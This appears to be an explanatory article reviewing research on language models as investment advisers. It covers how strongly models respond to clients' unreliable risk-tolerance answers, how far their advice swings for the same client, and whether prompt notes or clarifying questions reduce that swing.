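With search, all four models recommended more diversified portfolios. The three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. For GPT-5.4 itself, the average overlap between clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, perhaps because its searches led it to the same currently popular products for every client.

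Yet GPT-5.4's explanations seemed to improve with search. Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare explanations written with and without search for 100 clients. The two judges rated GPT-5.4's explanations with search as more specific in 72% of cases and deeper in 83%. They noted that the GPT-5.4 models discussed details such as the client's debts and taxes more when they had search. A user who read only the explanation could not have known that other clients were getting increasingly similar portfolios.

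*One Advisor for the Whole World?* found a similar mismatch when it put the same investment problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the advice was nearly uniform across countries and depended more on which model the household consulted. The advice also did not reflect the household's balance sheet (what it owns and owes), even when the prompt stated it. The easiest way to check whether a model has used a fact is to change the fact and ask again in a new chat.

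### How much weight risk tolerance deserves

Ross and Lo argue that a client's stated risk tolerance alone shouldn't be enough to predict the right portfolio, though they don't claim to know what that portfolio is for each client. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance in a 2025 study that tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, but considered it broadly appropriate.

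The simplest textbook model of investing supports Fieberg and colleagues. It divides money between stocks and a safe asset using this formula:

stock share = extra return expected from stocks / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

Suppose stocks are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20% and therefore a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.04) = 62.5% in stocks, and one with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 25%. The formula doesn't include age, income or debts, so if every client faces the same market, only risk aversion can make their portfolios differ.

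But the formula assumes that the investor has no salary, no debts and no date by which they need a house deposit. A 30-year-old nurse with a secure job can recover from a bad year in the market by saving more, while a retiree with the same savings and the same attitude to risk may have to sell at a loss to pay the rent. This is why suitability rules require advisers to consider these circumstances.

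The formula also needs a number for risk aversion, which a label like "moderately aggressive" doesn't provide. Ross and Lo point out that people overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and that a single question gives unreliable answers. A model that relies almost entirely on the user's answer can't correct for these errors.

GPT-4o's stock allocations are therefore hard to defend, since age, income and timeline together barely affect them. GPT-5.4, which puts 55% of the weight on risk tolerance, is harder to judge, because nobody has established what the figure should be and Ross and Lo did not give human advisers the same test. It is quite possible that good advisers would also give risk tolerance more than 50% of the weight.

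### How human advisers compare

Human advisers respond to more than the client's attitude to risk, including some factors unrelated to the client. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked professionals and lay people what share of an investor's portfolio should be in risky assets. Both groups adjusted to the investor's characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, and professionals tended to adjust more. But their advice also depended on their own characteristics and portfolios, and professionals were more influenced than lay people by their own income and risk aversion.

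Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared human financial advisers with ChatGPT and Gemini. They recruited 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe, who read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). The descriptions covered age, gender, wealth, income, investment experience and lifestyle, and the advisers had to judge each client's attitude to risk themselves. The models were given the same clients and questions.

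The human advisers' average portfolio choice was 3.68. When the prompt contained no details about a human adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower. The models also tended to adjust less to the client's risk preference. When the human advisers chose one portfolio higher for a bolder client than for a cautious one, the models' increase was usually less than one.

The advisers favoured portfolios like their own. Advisers whose own stock holdings were one standard deviation above average had real clients whose holdings were 0.3 standard deviations above average. This could partly be because clients willing to take more risk chose advisers who were too. But advisers with riskier portfolios were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to fictional clients, who could not choose their adviser. Gemini showed a similar tendency when the prompt included a human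 adviser's demographic details and portfolio, but not after Baeckström and Matkovskyy removed them. ChatGPT showed essentially no such effect.

The published study extended the comparison to nine models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most set-ups still bunched clients into safer portfolios and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers, and one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of human recommendations. That match is encouraging, but a model could recommend the right number of risky portfolios and still give them to the wrong clients.

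In this study, an investment of £100,000 grew to an estimated £230,700 over 20 years under the average human recommendation (about 4.3% a year), and to £189,100 under the most cautious model's recommendation (about 3.2% a year). A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove nearly all of the difference, leaving the human adviser's client with about £190,300.

These estimates depend on assumptions about future returns, and human advisers' recommendations aren't necessarily correct. Baeckström and Matkovskyy argue that the safer portfolios gave up growth without reducing long-run volatility much. That is a real loss for a wealthy client with 20 years to wait, but a less wealthy person who might need the money next year would have more reason to accept it.

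The most likely reason that some models compress the scale while others overreact to a risk rating is the form of the information. Ross and Lo's profiles contained a label such as "aggressive", whereas Baeckström and Matkovskyy's model had to infer each client's attitude to risk from a description. Models may react strongly to a label but weakly to a description that implies the same thing. This would also fit Liu and colleagues' tests with invented people, where the models' labels differed far more than the choices they made. In Cho and colleagues' results, wealth and age had a clear effect when they were the only facts in the prompt, but they may lose that effect when a risk label appears beside them. An experiment could check this by giving the same clients to the same model with and without the label.

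### Risks that a cautious label doesn't remove

Even if a model puts a suitable share of a portfolio in stocks, the stocks it picks may be riskier than the user expects. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several models. The resulting portfolios were undiversified and leaned towards large companies, recent winners and stocks that were expensive relative to the company's book value. The models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. Across several versions of the request, the portfolios did not earn detectably more than expected for their investment style, so investors got no clear reward for the lack of diversification.

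Putting the stock portion into a few much-discussed companies instead of a broad fund can undo a cautious allocation. Suppose the fund has a standard deviation of 16% a year and the group of companies has one of 30%. If a cautious saver puts 30% of their money into the fund and keeps the rest in cash, the portfolio's standard deviation is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8%. If the same 30% goes into the companies, it is 0.3 × 30 = 9%, which is as much risk as holding 56% in the fund.

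Ross and Lo's models had less opportunity to make this mistake, because they chose from a list of products that included broad index funds and no individual companies. But a portfolio of funds can still lean too heavily on one country. TU Dresden's *New Working Paper* (2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4's portfolios reflected investors' risk tolerance and risk capacity but favoured domestic investments and responded little to how long the money would stay invested. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its portfolios performed about as well for their risk as a professionally managed benchmark. Still, someone who checks only the split between stocks and bonds, which a stated risk preference changes most visibly, can easily miss this home bias.

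## When the same person gives a different answer

The experiments described so far took each client's answer about risk as given. But people often answer the same risk question differently the second time, even when little in their lives has changed. An adviser that follows the answer closely will then give the same person different advice on different days.

### How often people change their answer

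After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve reinterviewed the households from its 2007 Survey of Consumer Finances and asked them the same four-level question about risk. Bakshi and colleagues found that in the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% of respondents gave a different answer in 2009, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels, for example from refusing all risk to accepting above-average risk.

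The correlation between the two sets of answers, or test-retest reliability, was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the second. The correlation doesn't measure how many people changed their answer. If everyone rated themselves exactly one point lower the second time, every answer would change but the correlation would still be 1.

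A second set of repeated answers comes from the Basel-Berlin Risk Study. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Six months later, 109 of them repeated the measures. One item was a rating from 0 to 10 of their willingness to take risks in financial matters. Bakshi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.54 between the two ratings for these 109 people. A third of them changed their rating by two points or more, and one in six by three or more. Adding a further group retested in Basel brought the sample to 171 people and the correlation to 0.57.

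The Americans had a better reason to change their minds, since the stock market had crashed between their two interviews. *Perceived and Realized Risk Tolerance* (Schooley and Worden, 2016) found that 25.9% of households in the same panel became less willing to take risks, and the share refusing all risk rose from 40.7% to 46.2%. But almost 16% became more willing, which fear of another crash can't explain. The changes also had little to do with whether a household had lost money. Among households whose wealth fell, 27% became more cautious, compared with 24.4% of those whose wealth rose.

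The link was stronger for the hardest-hit families. In *Changes in Family Finances from 2007 to 2009*, Bricker, Bucks and colleagues compared families by how far they had moved in the wealth ranking. The share unwilling to take any financial risk rose by 11.8 percentage points among families that had dropped more than ten percentiles, by about 5 or 6 points among those that had moved less, and hardly at all among those that had climbed ten percentiles or more. Some of the new answers therefore reflected a real change of attitude, but most families did not move that far in the ranking, and many of them changed their answers anyway.

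### How stable risk tolerance is

These correlations are typical of questions about risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people, some of whom were followed for up to 20 years. They used a statistical model to separate random error from genuine change that builds up over time. After this separation, questions about willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61. The average was only 0.25 for tasks in which people choose between lotteries or play a gambling game, so these laboratory tasks are no substitute for asking people about risk.

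Frey and colleagues found the same ordering over six months, with average correlations of 0.68 for stated preferences and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. They also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common, and its correlation was 0.85. People therefore seem to have a fairly stable attitude to risk, which any one question measures poorly. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) describes this attitude as a distribution around a fairly stable average. Economic crises, passing emotions and stress can all shift a person's risk preference.

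The wording of the questions might be to blame. In *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) criticise the four-level question because people have to decide for themselves what "substantial", "above average" and "average" risks are. They prefer a question, already used in a large survey of older Americans, about choosing between two jobs. One job guarantees the family's current income for life. The other has a 50% chance of doubling it and a 50% chance of cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions vary the possible cut, and economists can convert the answers into a numerical estimate of risk tolerance.

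People answered this more precise question even less consistently. Among 693 people who answered it in both 1992 and 1994, the correlation between the two answers was 0.27, and almost half switched category. Kimball and colleagues estimated that random error varied about twice as much as true risk tolerance, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.73 on a logarithmic scale. The question may be harder, since few people have had to choose between two lifetime incomes.

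Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, followed 12,003 people in the same survey over ten years. The rank correlation between a person's repeated answers was only 0.18. Job loss, serious illness, and changes in income or wealth had little effect on the answers. Lasting differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation that Sahm could link to their characteristics and circumstances. Sahm concludes that risk tolerance itself changes only modestly and that most of the movement in answers is noise. That conclusion depends on treating every change that can't be linked to a recorded event as error, even if someone really did become more cautious after a friend went bankrupt.

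### The same client, advised twice

Bakshi and colleagues used the repeated answers to test seven language models in October 2026. They drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets from the American panel and wrote two prompts for each. Both prompts described the household as it was in 2007, but one gave the risk answer from 2007 and the other gave the answer from 2009. A pay rise or a lost job therefore couldn't explain any difference in the advice.

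One client was 46 years old, with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and financial assets of $37,000. This client was willing to take "average financial risks expecting to earn average returns". The model had to reply with a single number, the percentage of those financial assets to hold in stocks.

The swing is the average difference between the two recommendations. Because this average includes households that gave the same answer twice, Bakshi and colleagues also calculated it for only the households whose answer changed. As a control, they sent the same prompts twice for the first 200 households to measure how much the advice varies by chance.

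| Model | Swing, all households | Swing where the answer changed | Same prompt sent twice | Change per answer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
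| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

All figures are percentage points of the recommended stock share. Depending on the model, the recommended share changed by at least 20 points for 23% to 35% of households. The control column shows that chance explains very little of this.

Rewording the prompt changed no model's swing by more than 2.5 points. Bakshi and colleagues tried telling the model that it must act in the client's best interest, having clients describe themselves in the first person, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. The crisis didn't seem to matter either, since the swing was 11.2 to 17.7 points with the Basel-Berlin ratings, which were collected six months apart in calmer times.

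The researchers described 100 other households to the models eleven times each, once at every rating from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, so the two-point change that a third of people make within six months would shift the recommendation by roughly 11 to 16 percentage points. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth.

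Any human adviser who followed the answer this closely would have the same problem, and Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that the models are worse. But they cite an earlier finding by Rumpf and colleagues that a language model responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as human advisers did. At that ratio, human advisers would pass on about a third as much of the noise in a person's answers.

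### How much the advice should move

To work out how much a new answer should change the advice, Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for unreliable measurements. It treats a person's answer *x* as the sum of their true attitude *t* and some random noise *e*:

*x* = *t* + *e*

The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from their true attitudes. When the same people answer twice, the noise is different each time and only the attitude carries over. The correlation between the two answers therefore estimates ρ, which is 0.47 for the American households.

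If the total variance of the answers is 1, then 0.47 of it is attitude and 0.53 is noise. An adviser can also predict part of the answer from the client's age, education, income and wealth, which explained 0.21 of the variance (*R*²) in the American panel. All of this 0.21 must belong to the attitude part, since noise is unrelated to these facts.

An adviser who has read the facts already has that 0.21. The answer adds the other 0.79, of which 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 is attitude and the rest noise. The discount factor λ is the share of this new information that is real:

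λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

If *m* is the answer that the facts predict, the best estimate of the client's attitude is a third of the way from *m* to the answer they actually gave:

estimated attitude = *m* + λ(*x* − *m*)

Suppose a model recommends 50% in stocks for a client who accepts average risk, and 78% when the same client ticks "above average". This 28-point change for one level is about what GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 produce. With the discount, the estimate of the client's attitude rises by only a third of a level, so the recommendation rises by about 9 points (28 × 0.33), to 59%.

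The discount depends on what else the adviser knows. An adviser with no other facts has to rely more on the answer, however noisy it is. The Basel-Berlin profiles contained almost nothing that helped predict the rating, so *R*² was near 0 and the discount factor equalled the reliability, 0.57.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 9-point figure assumes that 28 points is the model's response to a real one-level difference in attitude. If the model already allows for noise in people's answers, discounting its advice again would overcorrect. Bakshi and colleagues checked this by adding a line to the prompts for the first 200 households, telling the models that answers to the question are very reliable and that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked again. A model that normally discounts the answer should respond to it more strongly with this line in the prompt.

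Five of the seven models barely discounted the answer for its unreliability. Their normal response was 96% to 100% of their response with the added line, while the formula gives 33%. Claude Haiku 5.5 (89%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (77%) may discount a little. If we take the response with the added line as the model's true response to attitude, the swings were between 2.4 times (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 3.3 times (Mistral Large 4) what the answer's reliability justifies.

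This check is inconclusive. These multiples are too high if a model ignores the line and keeps discounting, and too low if it treats the line as a request to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would.

The formula also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and circumstances, and that each level changes the advice by the same amount. Neither assumption is exactly right. People who have never invested may answer more erratically than others, and a recommendation already at 0% can't go lower. When Bakshi and colleagues treated the four answers as rough readings of a continuous scale, which avoids assuming that the levels are equally spaced, the multiples fell to between 2.0 and 2.7.

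The result depends most on the reliability. If some people really changed their attitude between 2007 and 2009, a reliability of 0.47 is too low and the advice should move further. The table shows the result at higher reliabilities. The discount factors come from the formula with *R*² held at 0.21, and the last column gives the range that Bakshi and colleagues found across the seven models.

| Assumed reliability | Discount factor | Justified change for a model that moves 28 points per level | Actual swing as a multiple of the justified swing |
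|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 9 points | 2.4–3.3 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 13 points | 1.8–2.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 14 points | 1.6–2.2 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 17 points | 1.4–1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 21 points | 1.1–1.5 |

The reliability is probably about 0.6. The six-month retest, with no crisis between the two tests, gave 0.57. Bagaïni and colleagues' estimate of 0.61 comes from far more people and excludes gradual changes in attitude, as the formula requires. Frey and colleagues' average for stated preferences is 0.68, but many of those measures combine several questions, so that figure is high for a single question. At 0.6, the models move their advice about twice as much as they should. Even at 0.8, which is higher than any retest of a single question that Bakshi and colleagues know of, six of the models still move it too much, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 moves it by about the right amount.

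A retest can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. Someone who thinks that "average financial risks" means a savings account will misread the question the same way both times, and this mistake will raise the correlation just as a stable attitude would. Kimball and colleagues allowed for such persistent errors in the question about jobs and found that they varied as much from person to person as true risk tolerance did. If the four-level question has a similar problem, the justified changes in the table are too large.

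The calculation starts from how each model adjusts its advice to a client's attitude, then works out what the model would recommend if it allowed for noise. It doesn't determine the right stock share for anyone, so a model that consistently recommended bad investments to every client could still pass.

### Whose advice changes most

Younger clients get the least stable advice. The swing averaged 20.4 points across the seven models for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. One reason is that 53% of the younger households in the panel changed their answer, compared with 34% of the older ones. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that young adults answer risk questions less consistently than middle-aged people.

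The other reason is that the models respond more strongly to a young client's answer. One point on the 0–10 scale moved the recommended stock share by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for those aged 60 and over. At the cautious end, both groups got few stocks. At a rating of 10, the younger clients got 85% on average and the older ones 55%, because the models limit how much stock an older person should hold. This limit is ordinary financial advice, but it means a young client's recommendation can vary more when their answer changes.

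Less wealthy households also had larger swings, at 17.1 points for the poorest third and 11.2 for the richest. Most of that gap seems to come from age, since the median age was 40 in the poorest third and 55 in the richest. When Bakshi and colleagues compared households of similar age, income and education, the remaining effect of wealth was too small to distinguish from zero. The poorest Americans might be different, but the study excluded them by requiring $5,000 in financial assets.

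A large swing matters more to a 30-year-old, whose savings have decades to grow. Someone who gives a cautious answer on a bad day and follows the advice could hold few stocks for years if nobody asks again.

### Warning the model or asking more questions

The easiest remedy is to state in the prompt that the answer is unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement when asked again a couple of years later. This reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

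A model could eliminate the swing by telling everyone to hold 50% in stocks, so a smaller swing isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers therefore also compared the swing with the spread, or how much the advice differs from one client to another. For four of the models, the swing clearly fell by more than the spread. These models had come to give less weight to the risk answer and more to stable facts, mainly age. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, with a swing of 5.2 points, close to the 4.6 that the formula recommends for it.

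The note also changed how much risk the models recommended. Clients who had refused all financial risk were given 22% in stocks on average, up from 4% without the note, while the allocation for clients at the two riskiest levels fell by only 6 to 8 points. Because cautious answers are common, the average percentage in stocks rose in six of the seven models, by 3.1 to 8.8 points. Bakshi and colleagues conclude that the models were moving everyone towards a generic middle allocation.

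The rise for cautious clients is less damning than it looks, since the formula would do something similar. Number the levels from 1 (no risk) to 4, and take a client who answers 1 but whose facts predict 1.8. The estimated attitude is 1.8 − 0.33 × 0.8, or about 1.54. For a model that moves 28 points per level, this adds about 15 points of stocks. But the formula treats bolder clients the same way, and one who answers 3 when the facts predict 2.2 would lose about 15 points. These changes nearly cancel out, so the formula moves the average by only about 2 points. The models raised the cautious clients' stock share without lowering the bold clients' share to match. (Whether an adviser should overrule a client who refuses all risk is a separate question, which no formula can answer.)

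The note worked less well when the profile contained little else. In the Basel-Berlin profiles, it reduced the swing for most models, but also the differences between people. Claude Haiku 5.5 raised its average stock share by 16.1 points, and by 25 points for people who had rated themselves between 0 and 2.

Another remedy is to collect more answers. If several questions measure the same attitude and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out in the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* such questions, each with reliability ρ:

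reliability of the average = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Three questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would have a combined reliability of 1.41 / 1.94 = 0.73. This agrees with Bagaïni and colleagues' finding that measures with several questions are considerably more reliable than single questions. The same arithmetic applies to one question asked on three occasions, so an adviser could also keep a returning client's old answers and average them with the new one.

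Bakshi and colleagues tried a version of this with the Basel-Berlin participants, who had also said how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. Adding these three answers to the prompt reduced the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models. But the advice also varied less from person to person, and in six models the researchers detected no change in the swing relative to the spread. The clearest effect was a drop of 5.8 to 12.1 points in the recommended share of stocks.

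This doesn't rule out a proper questionnaire. A cautious person might well be willing to buy government bonds, so that willingness isn't another measure of the same attitude. Frey and colleagues similarly found that combining several lottery tasks into one factor did little to improve reliability. Averaging helps only if the questions measure a shared, stable attitude, and nobody has run the same-client test with a validated set of risk questions.

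### Asking the client which answer is right

Neither remedy can distinguish a client who ticked the wrong box from one who has become more cautious. A human adviser who noticed the changed answer would probably ask about it. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the American households, fixing their plan and analysis before collecting any answers.

The prompt gave each client's 2007 answer as their previous answer, and the researchers invented three versions of what happened next. In the first, the client gave the same answer again and confirmed it. In the second, the client gave an answer one level away but, when asked, said that they had misunderstood the statements and the old answer still held. In the third, the client gave the same new answer as in the second but said that the change was deliberate. In all three versions, the adviser asked the same question about which statement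 described the client's current willingness to take risk and, if this was new, whether the reason was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty.

A good adviser should ignore the mistake and follow the deliberate change. The unwanted swing is how far the advice moved after a mistake, and the other column shows how far it moved in the right direction after a deliberate change. Both are averages over the seven models, in percentage points.

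| How the model gave its advice | Unwanted swing | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| At once, with the note about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| With the question and reply included in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

Without asking, the models could not tell a mistake from a deliberate change, so they followed both. The note halved their response to both. The clarifying question nearly eliminated the swing in advice caused by mistakes. For clients who had previously refused all risk, that swing fell from 40.2 points to 0.8. The remaining swing overall was no larger than chance would produce, since sending the same prompt twice in this test moved the advice by 1.1 to 4.3 points. The question also made the models respond slightly more strongly to deliberate changes.

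The last row shows that the conversation itself wasn't needed. A form that showed clients their previous answer and asked about any difference could give the model the same information.

One small side effect was that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients who had merely confirmed their old answer, perhaps because being asked about risk made it more prominent. The other six models passed the researchers' test for such shifts.

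These results are close to the best a clarifying question could achieve, because the scripted clients always knew what they wanted and said so. Those who had answered by mistake named the statement that still applied, and the model only had to use it. Real clients may say they aren't sure, an option the question offered but no scripted client chose. Others may invent a reason, such as someone who ticked a different box without thinking but says they reconsidered. This could easily happen, and the model would then rely on the accidental answer with more confidence than before.

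The set-up also gave the model the client's previous answer and the right question to ask. With a new client, the model would have no previous answer for comparison, and the test doesn't show whether it would ask the question unprompted. Bakshi and colleagues point out that a longer conversation could even increase the swing if the model gives too much weight to whatever the client said last.

The scripts also can't show how many of the real changes between 2007 and 2009 were mistakes, because nobody asked the households. Researchers could test this with real people by asking returning clients about any change in their answer, then repeating the risk question a few months later. If clients were no more likely to repeat their clarified answers than their original ones, the clarifying question would have made the advice look steadier, but the adviser would have learned little about the client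 from it.

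## How models ask clarifying questions, and what this gains

Bakshi and colleagues wrote the clarifying question that worked so well in their scripted test. In ordinary use, an assistant has to decide for itself whether to ask a question and what to ask.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the expected gain from the reply exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take this rule from decision theory and turn it into a calculation that a language model can carry out:

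value of a question = expected value of the best answer after the reply − expected value of the best answer now

The model should ask only if this value is greater than *c*, the burden the question places on the user. This burden is mainly time and effort, but a question about health or debts may also involve information the user would rather keep private.

Suppose a saver asks for a portfolio without saying whether they are cautious or bold. A portfolio that matches their attitude is worth 10 to them, a mismatched one is worth 2, and a compromise is worth 7. If both attitudes are equally likely, a guess is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average, so without asking, the model should choose the compromise. If it asks and the reply reveals the saver's attitude, it can provide the matching portfolio. Asking therefore gains 10 − 7 = 3, and the model should ask if the burden of asking is less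 than 3 on the same scale.

If the model is already 90% sure that the saver is cautious, the cautious portfolio is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 on average. The question then adds only 0.8, so it is worth asking only if the inconvenience amounts to less than that. A better compromise also makes asking less valuable. If the compromise were worth 9 instead of 7, the question would add only 1, even when the saver is equally likely to be cautious or not.

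These figures assume that the saver's reply is always accurate, but replies about risk often aren't. Suppose the reply matches the saver's true attitude 80% of the time. At even odds, following it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so the question's value falls from 3 to 1.4. If the model was already 90% sure that the saver is cautious, the question is worth nothing, because neither reply would change the advice. The probability that the saver is cautious and replies "bold" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the saver is bold and replies "bold" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. After a reply of "bold", the saver would therefore still be cautious with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, and the cautious portfolio would still be the best choice.

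A model that asks whenever it is uncertain will ask some useless questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of methods that pick whichever question reduces uncertainty the most, because that question may reveal a lot about the user that is irrelevant to the task.

They also point out that users can correct an answer after they see it. Suppose that answering a question reduces the value to the saver by 1, and that correcting a wrong portfolio does too. At even odds, asking yields 10 − 1 = 9, while guessing yields 9.5 on average because the saver has to correct the model only half the time. Guessing is better here, but only because the saver notices the mistake before acting on it. Someone who asked for a picture of a red car can see that the car is blue, but a saver may not find out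 that a portfolio is too risky until the market falls.

### Telling a model to ask

The simplest method is to prompt the model to ask questions before it answers. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) credits Belinda Li and her co-authors with an early version from 2023, Generative Active Task Elicitation. In this version, a language model works out what users want by talking to them in ordinary language instead of giving them a fixed form.

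A model told simply to ask questions when needed must judge when it knows enough, and models don't judge this reliably. Dong and colleagues found that this instruction worked better than never asking, but inconsistently. They attribute the inconsistency to the model's poor sense of its own confidence. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions at higher reasoning effort.

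In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) measured how much a plain instruction helps across 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics and medical exams to everyday social situations, and paired each problem with ten invented users, making 10,000 combinations. The users differed in how they wanted things explained, such as how much jargon they could follow and whether they liked analogies. The same user could have different preferences for different problems.

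Each model worked under three conditions:

- **No profile:** the model saw only the problem.
- **Ask first:** the prompt told the model to find out the user's preferences before answering, within five turns. A language model played the user and replied truthfully but volunteered nothing.
- **Full profile:** the prompt listed all of the user's preferences for that problem.

GPT-4.1 then graded the final answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the researchers averaged the grades, giving more weight to the preferences that mattered most to the user. To compare models, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved by asking:

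normalised score = 100 × (ask first − no profile) / (full profile − no profile)

A score of 100 means asking questions worked as well as having the user's full profile, 0 means asking did not help, and a negative score means the answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

### One conversation, scored

One of the invented users was Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer in Hanoi, who needed help with a puzzle about percentages of students at a party. She wanted a very detailed explanation with visual aids, comparisons with gardening and chances to try things herself. Without a profile, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a correct solution in numbered steps and scored 2.82.

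In the ask-first condition, Haiku asked whether she wanted a step-by-step solution or guidance on how to approach the problem, and she chose the steps. It then asked her to confirm the percentages, which the puzzle had already stated. The new solution was again correct and in numbered steps, but it scored only 2.56. With the full profile, Haiku greeted her in Vietnamese, compared the students to flowers in a bouquet and scored 4.06. The normalised score for asking is therefore

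100 × (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82) = −21

By the calculation above, both questions had almost no value. Haiku would have solved the puzzle step by step anyway, and the second question wasn't about Lan's preferences. The score fell partly because the new solution left out the earlier one's check of the result, which Lan could follow and repeat.

Some of the fall may also be noise in the grading. GPT-4.1 gave the original solution 1 out of 5 for its connection to the real world and the later one 3, although both described the same party and used the same equations. Such errors matter less in the main results, which average over 1,000 combinations for each model and task.

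### When asking made answers worse

Asking clarifying questions produced a worse fit than having no profile in 61 of the 210 model-task pairs (29%). Six of those 61 scores were less than one point below zero, so some of them may be due to chance. Others were far lower, such as −50.4 for OpenAI's o3 on a test of logic. The highest score across all 210 pairs was 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics.

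The 210 scores average about 7, meaning that asking questions achieved about 7% of the improvement that the full profile made possible. Five models improved on all ten tasks, including Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit the user better. But when Li and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved the fit on social problems and worsened it in mathematics and science. The fit also depended on what the models asked and how they used the replies.

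Personalising the answers also made them less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no profile, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% when they asked questions first. Two thirds of the 5.1-point loss appeared without a conversation, so most of it seems to come from adapting to the preferences rather than asking about them. Accuracy fell by 12.1% in competition mathematics but rose by 5.4% in one test of common sense.

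Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training has taught models a few reliable ways to solve mathematical problems, which they can't use if, for example, the user doesn't know calculus. Whatever the cause, users would have gotten more correct answers, on average, by leaving their style preferences out of mathematical questions.

The 29% figure comes from simulated users whose preferences concerned only the style of an explanation. A question about when someone needs their money is more likely to be useful, because the reply changes which answer is right. Three graduate students agreed only moderately about which preferences were relevant to each problem in a sample of 20, so some of the questions that missed the listed preferences may still have been reasonable.

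### Newer models

The models in *PrefDisco* date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones may ask better questions, but the newer evidence is indirect. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 16 models on noticing what users leave unsaid, using 198 invented conversations. In two of its three categories, the models did about as well as they do on ordinary tests of ability. In the third, "recovery", no model passed more than 37% of the cases, and skill at reasoning or coding did not predict success.

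*ProactBench* attributes this weakness to the models' default behaviour rather than a limit on their ability. If so, it would be easier to fix through training. The 37% can't be compared directly with the results in *PrefDisco*, because noticing an unspoken need isn't the same as asking about it.

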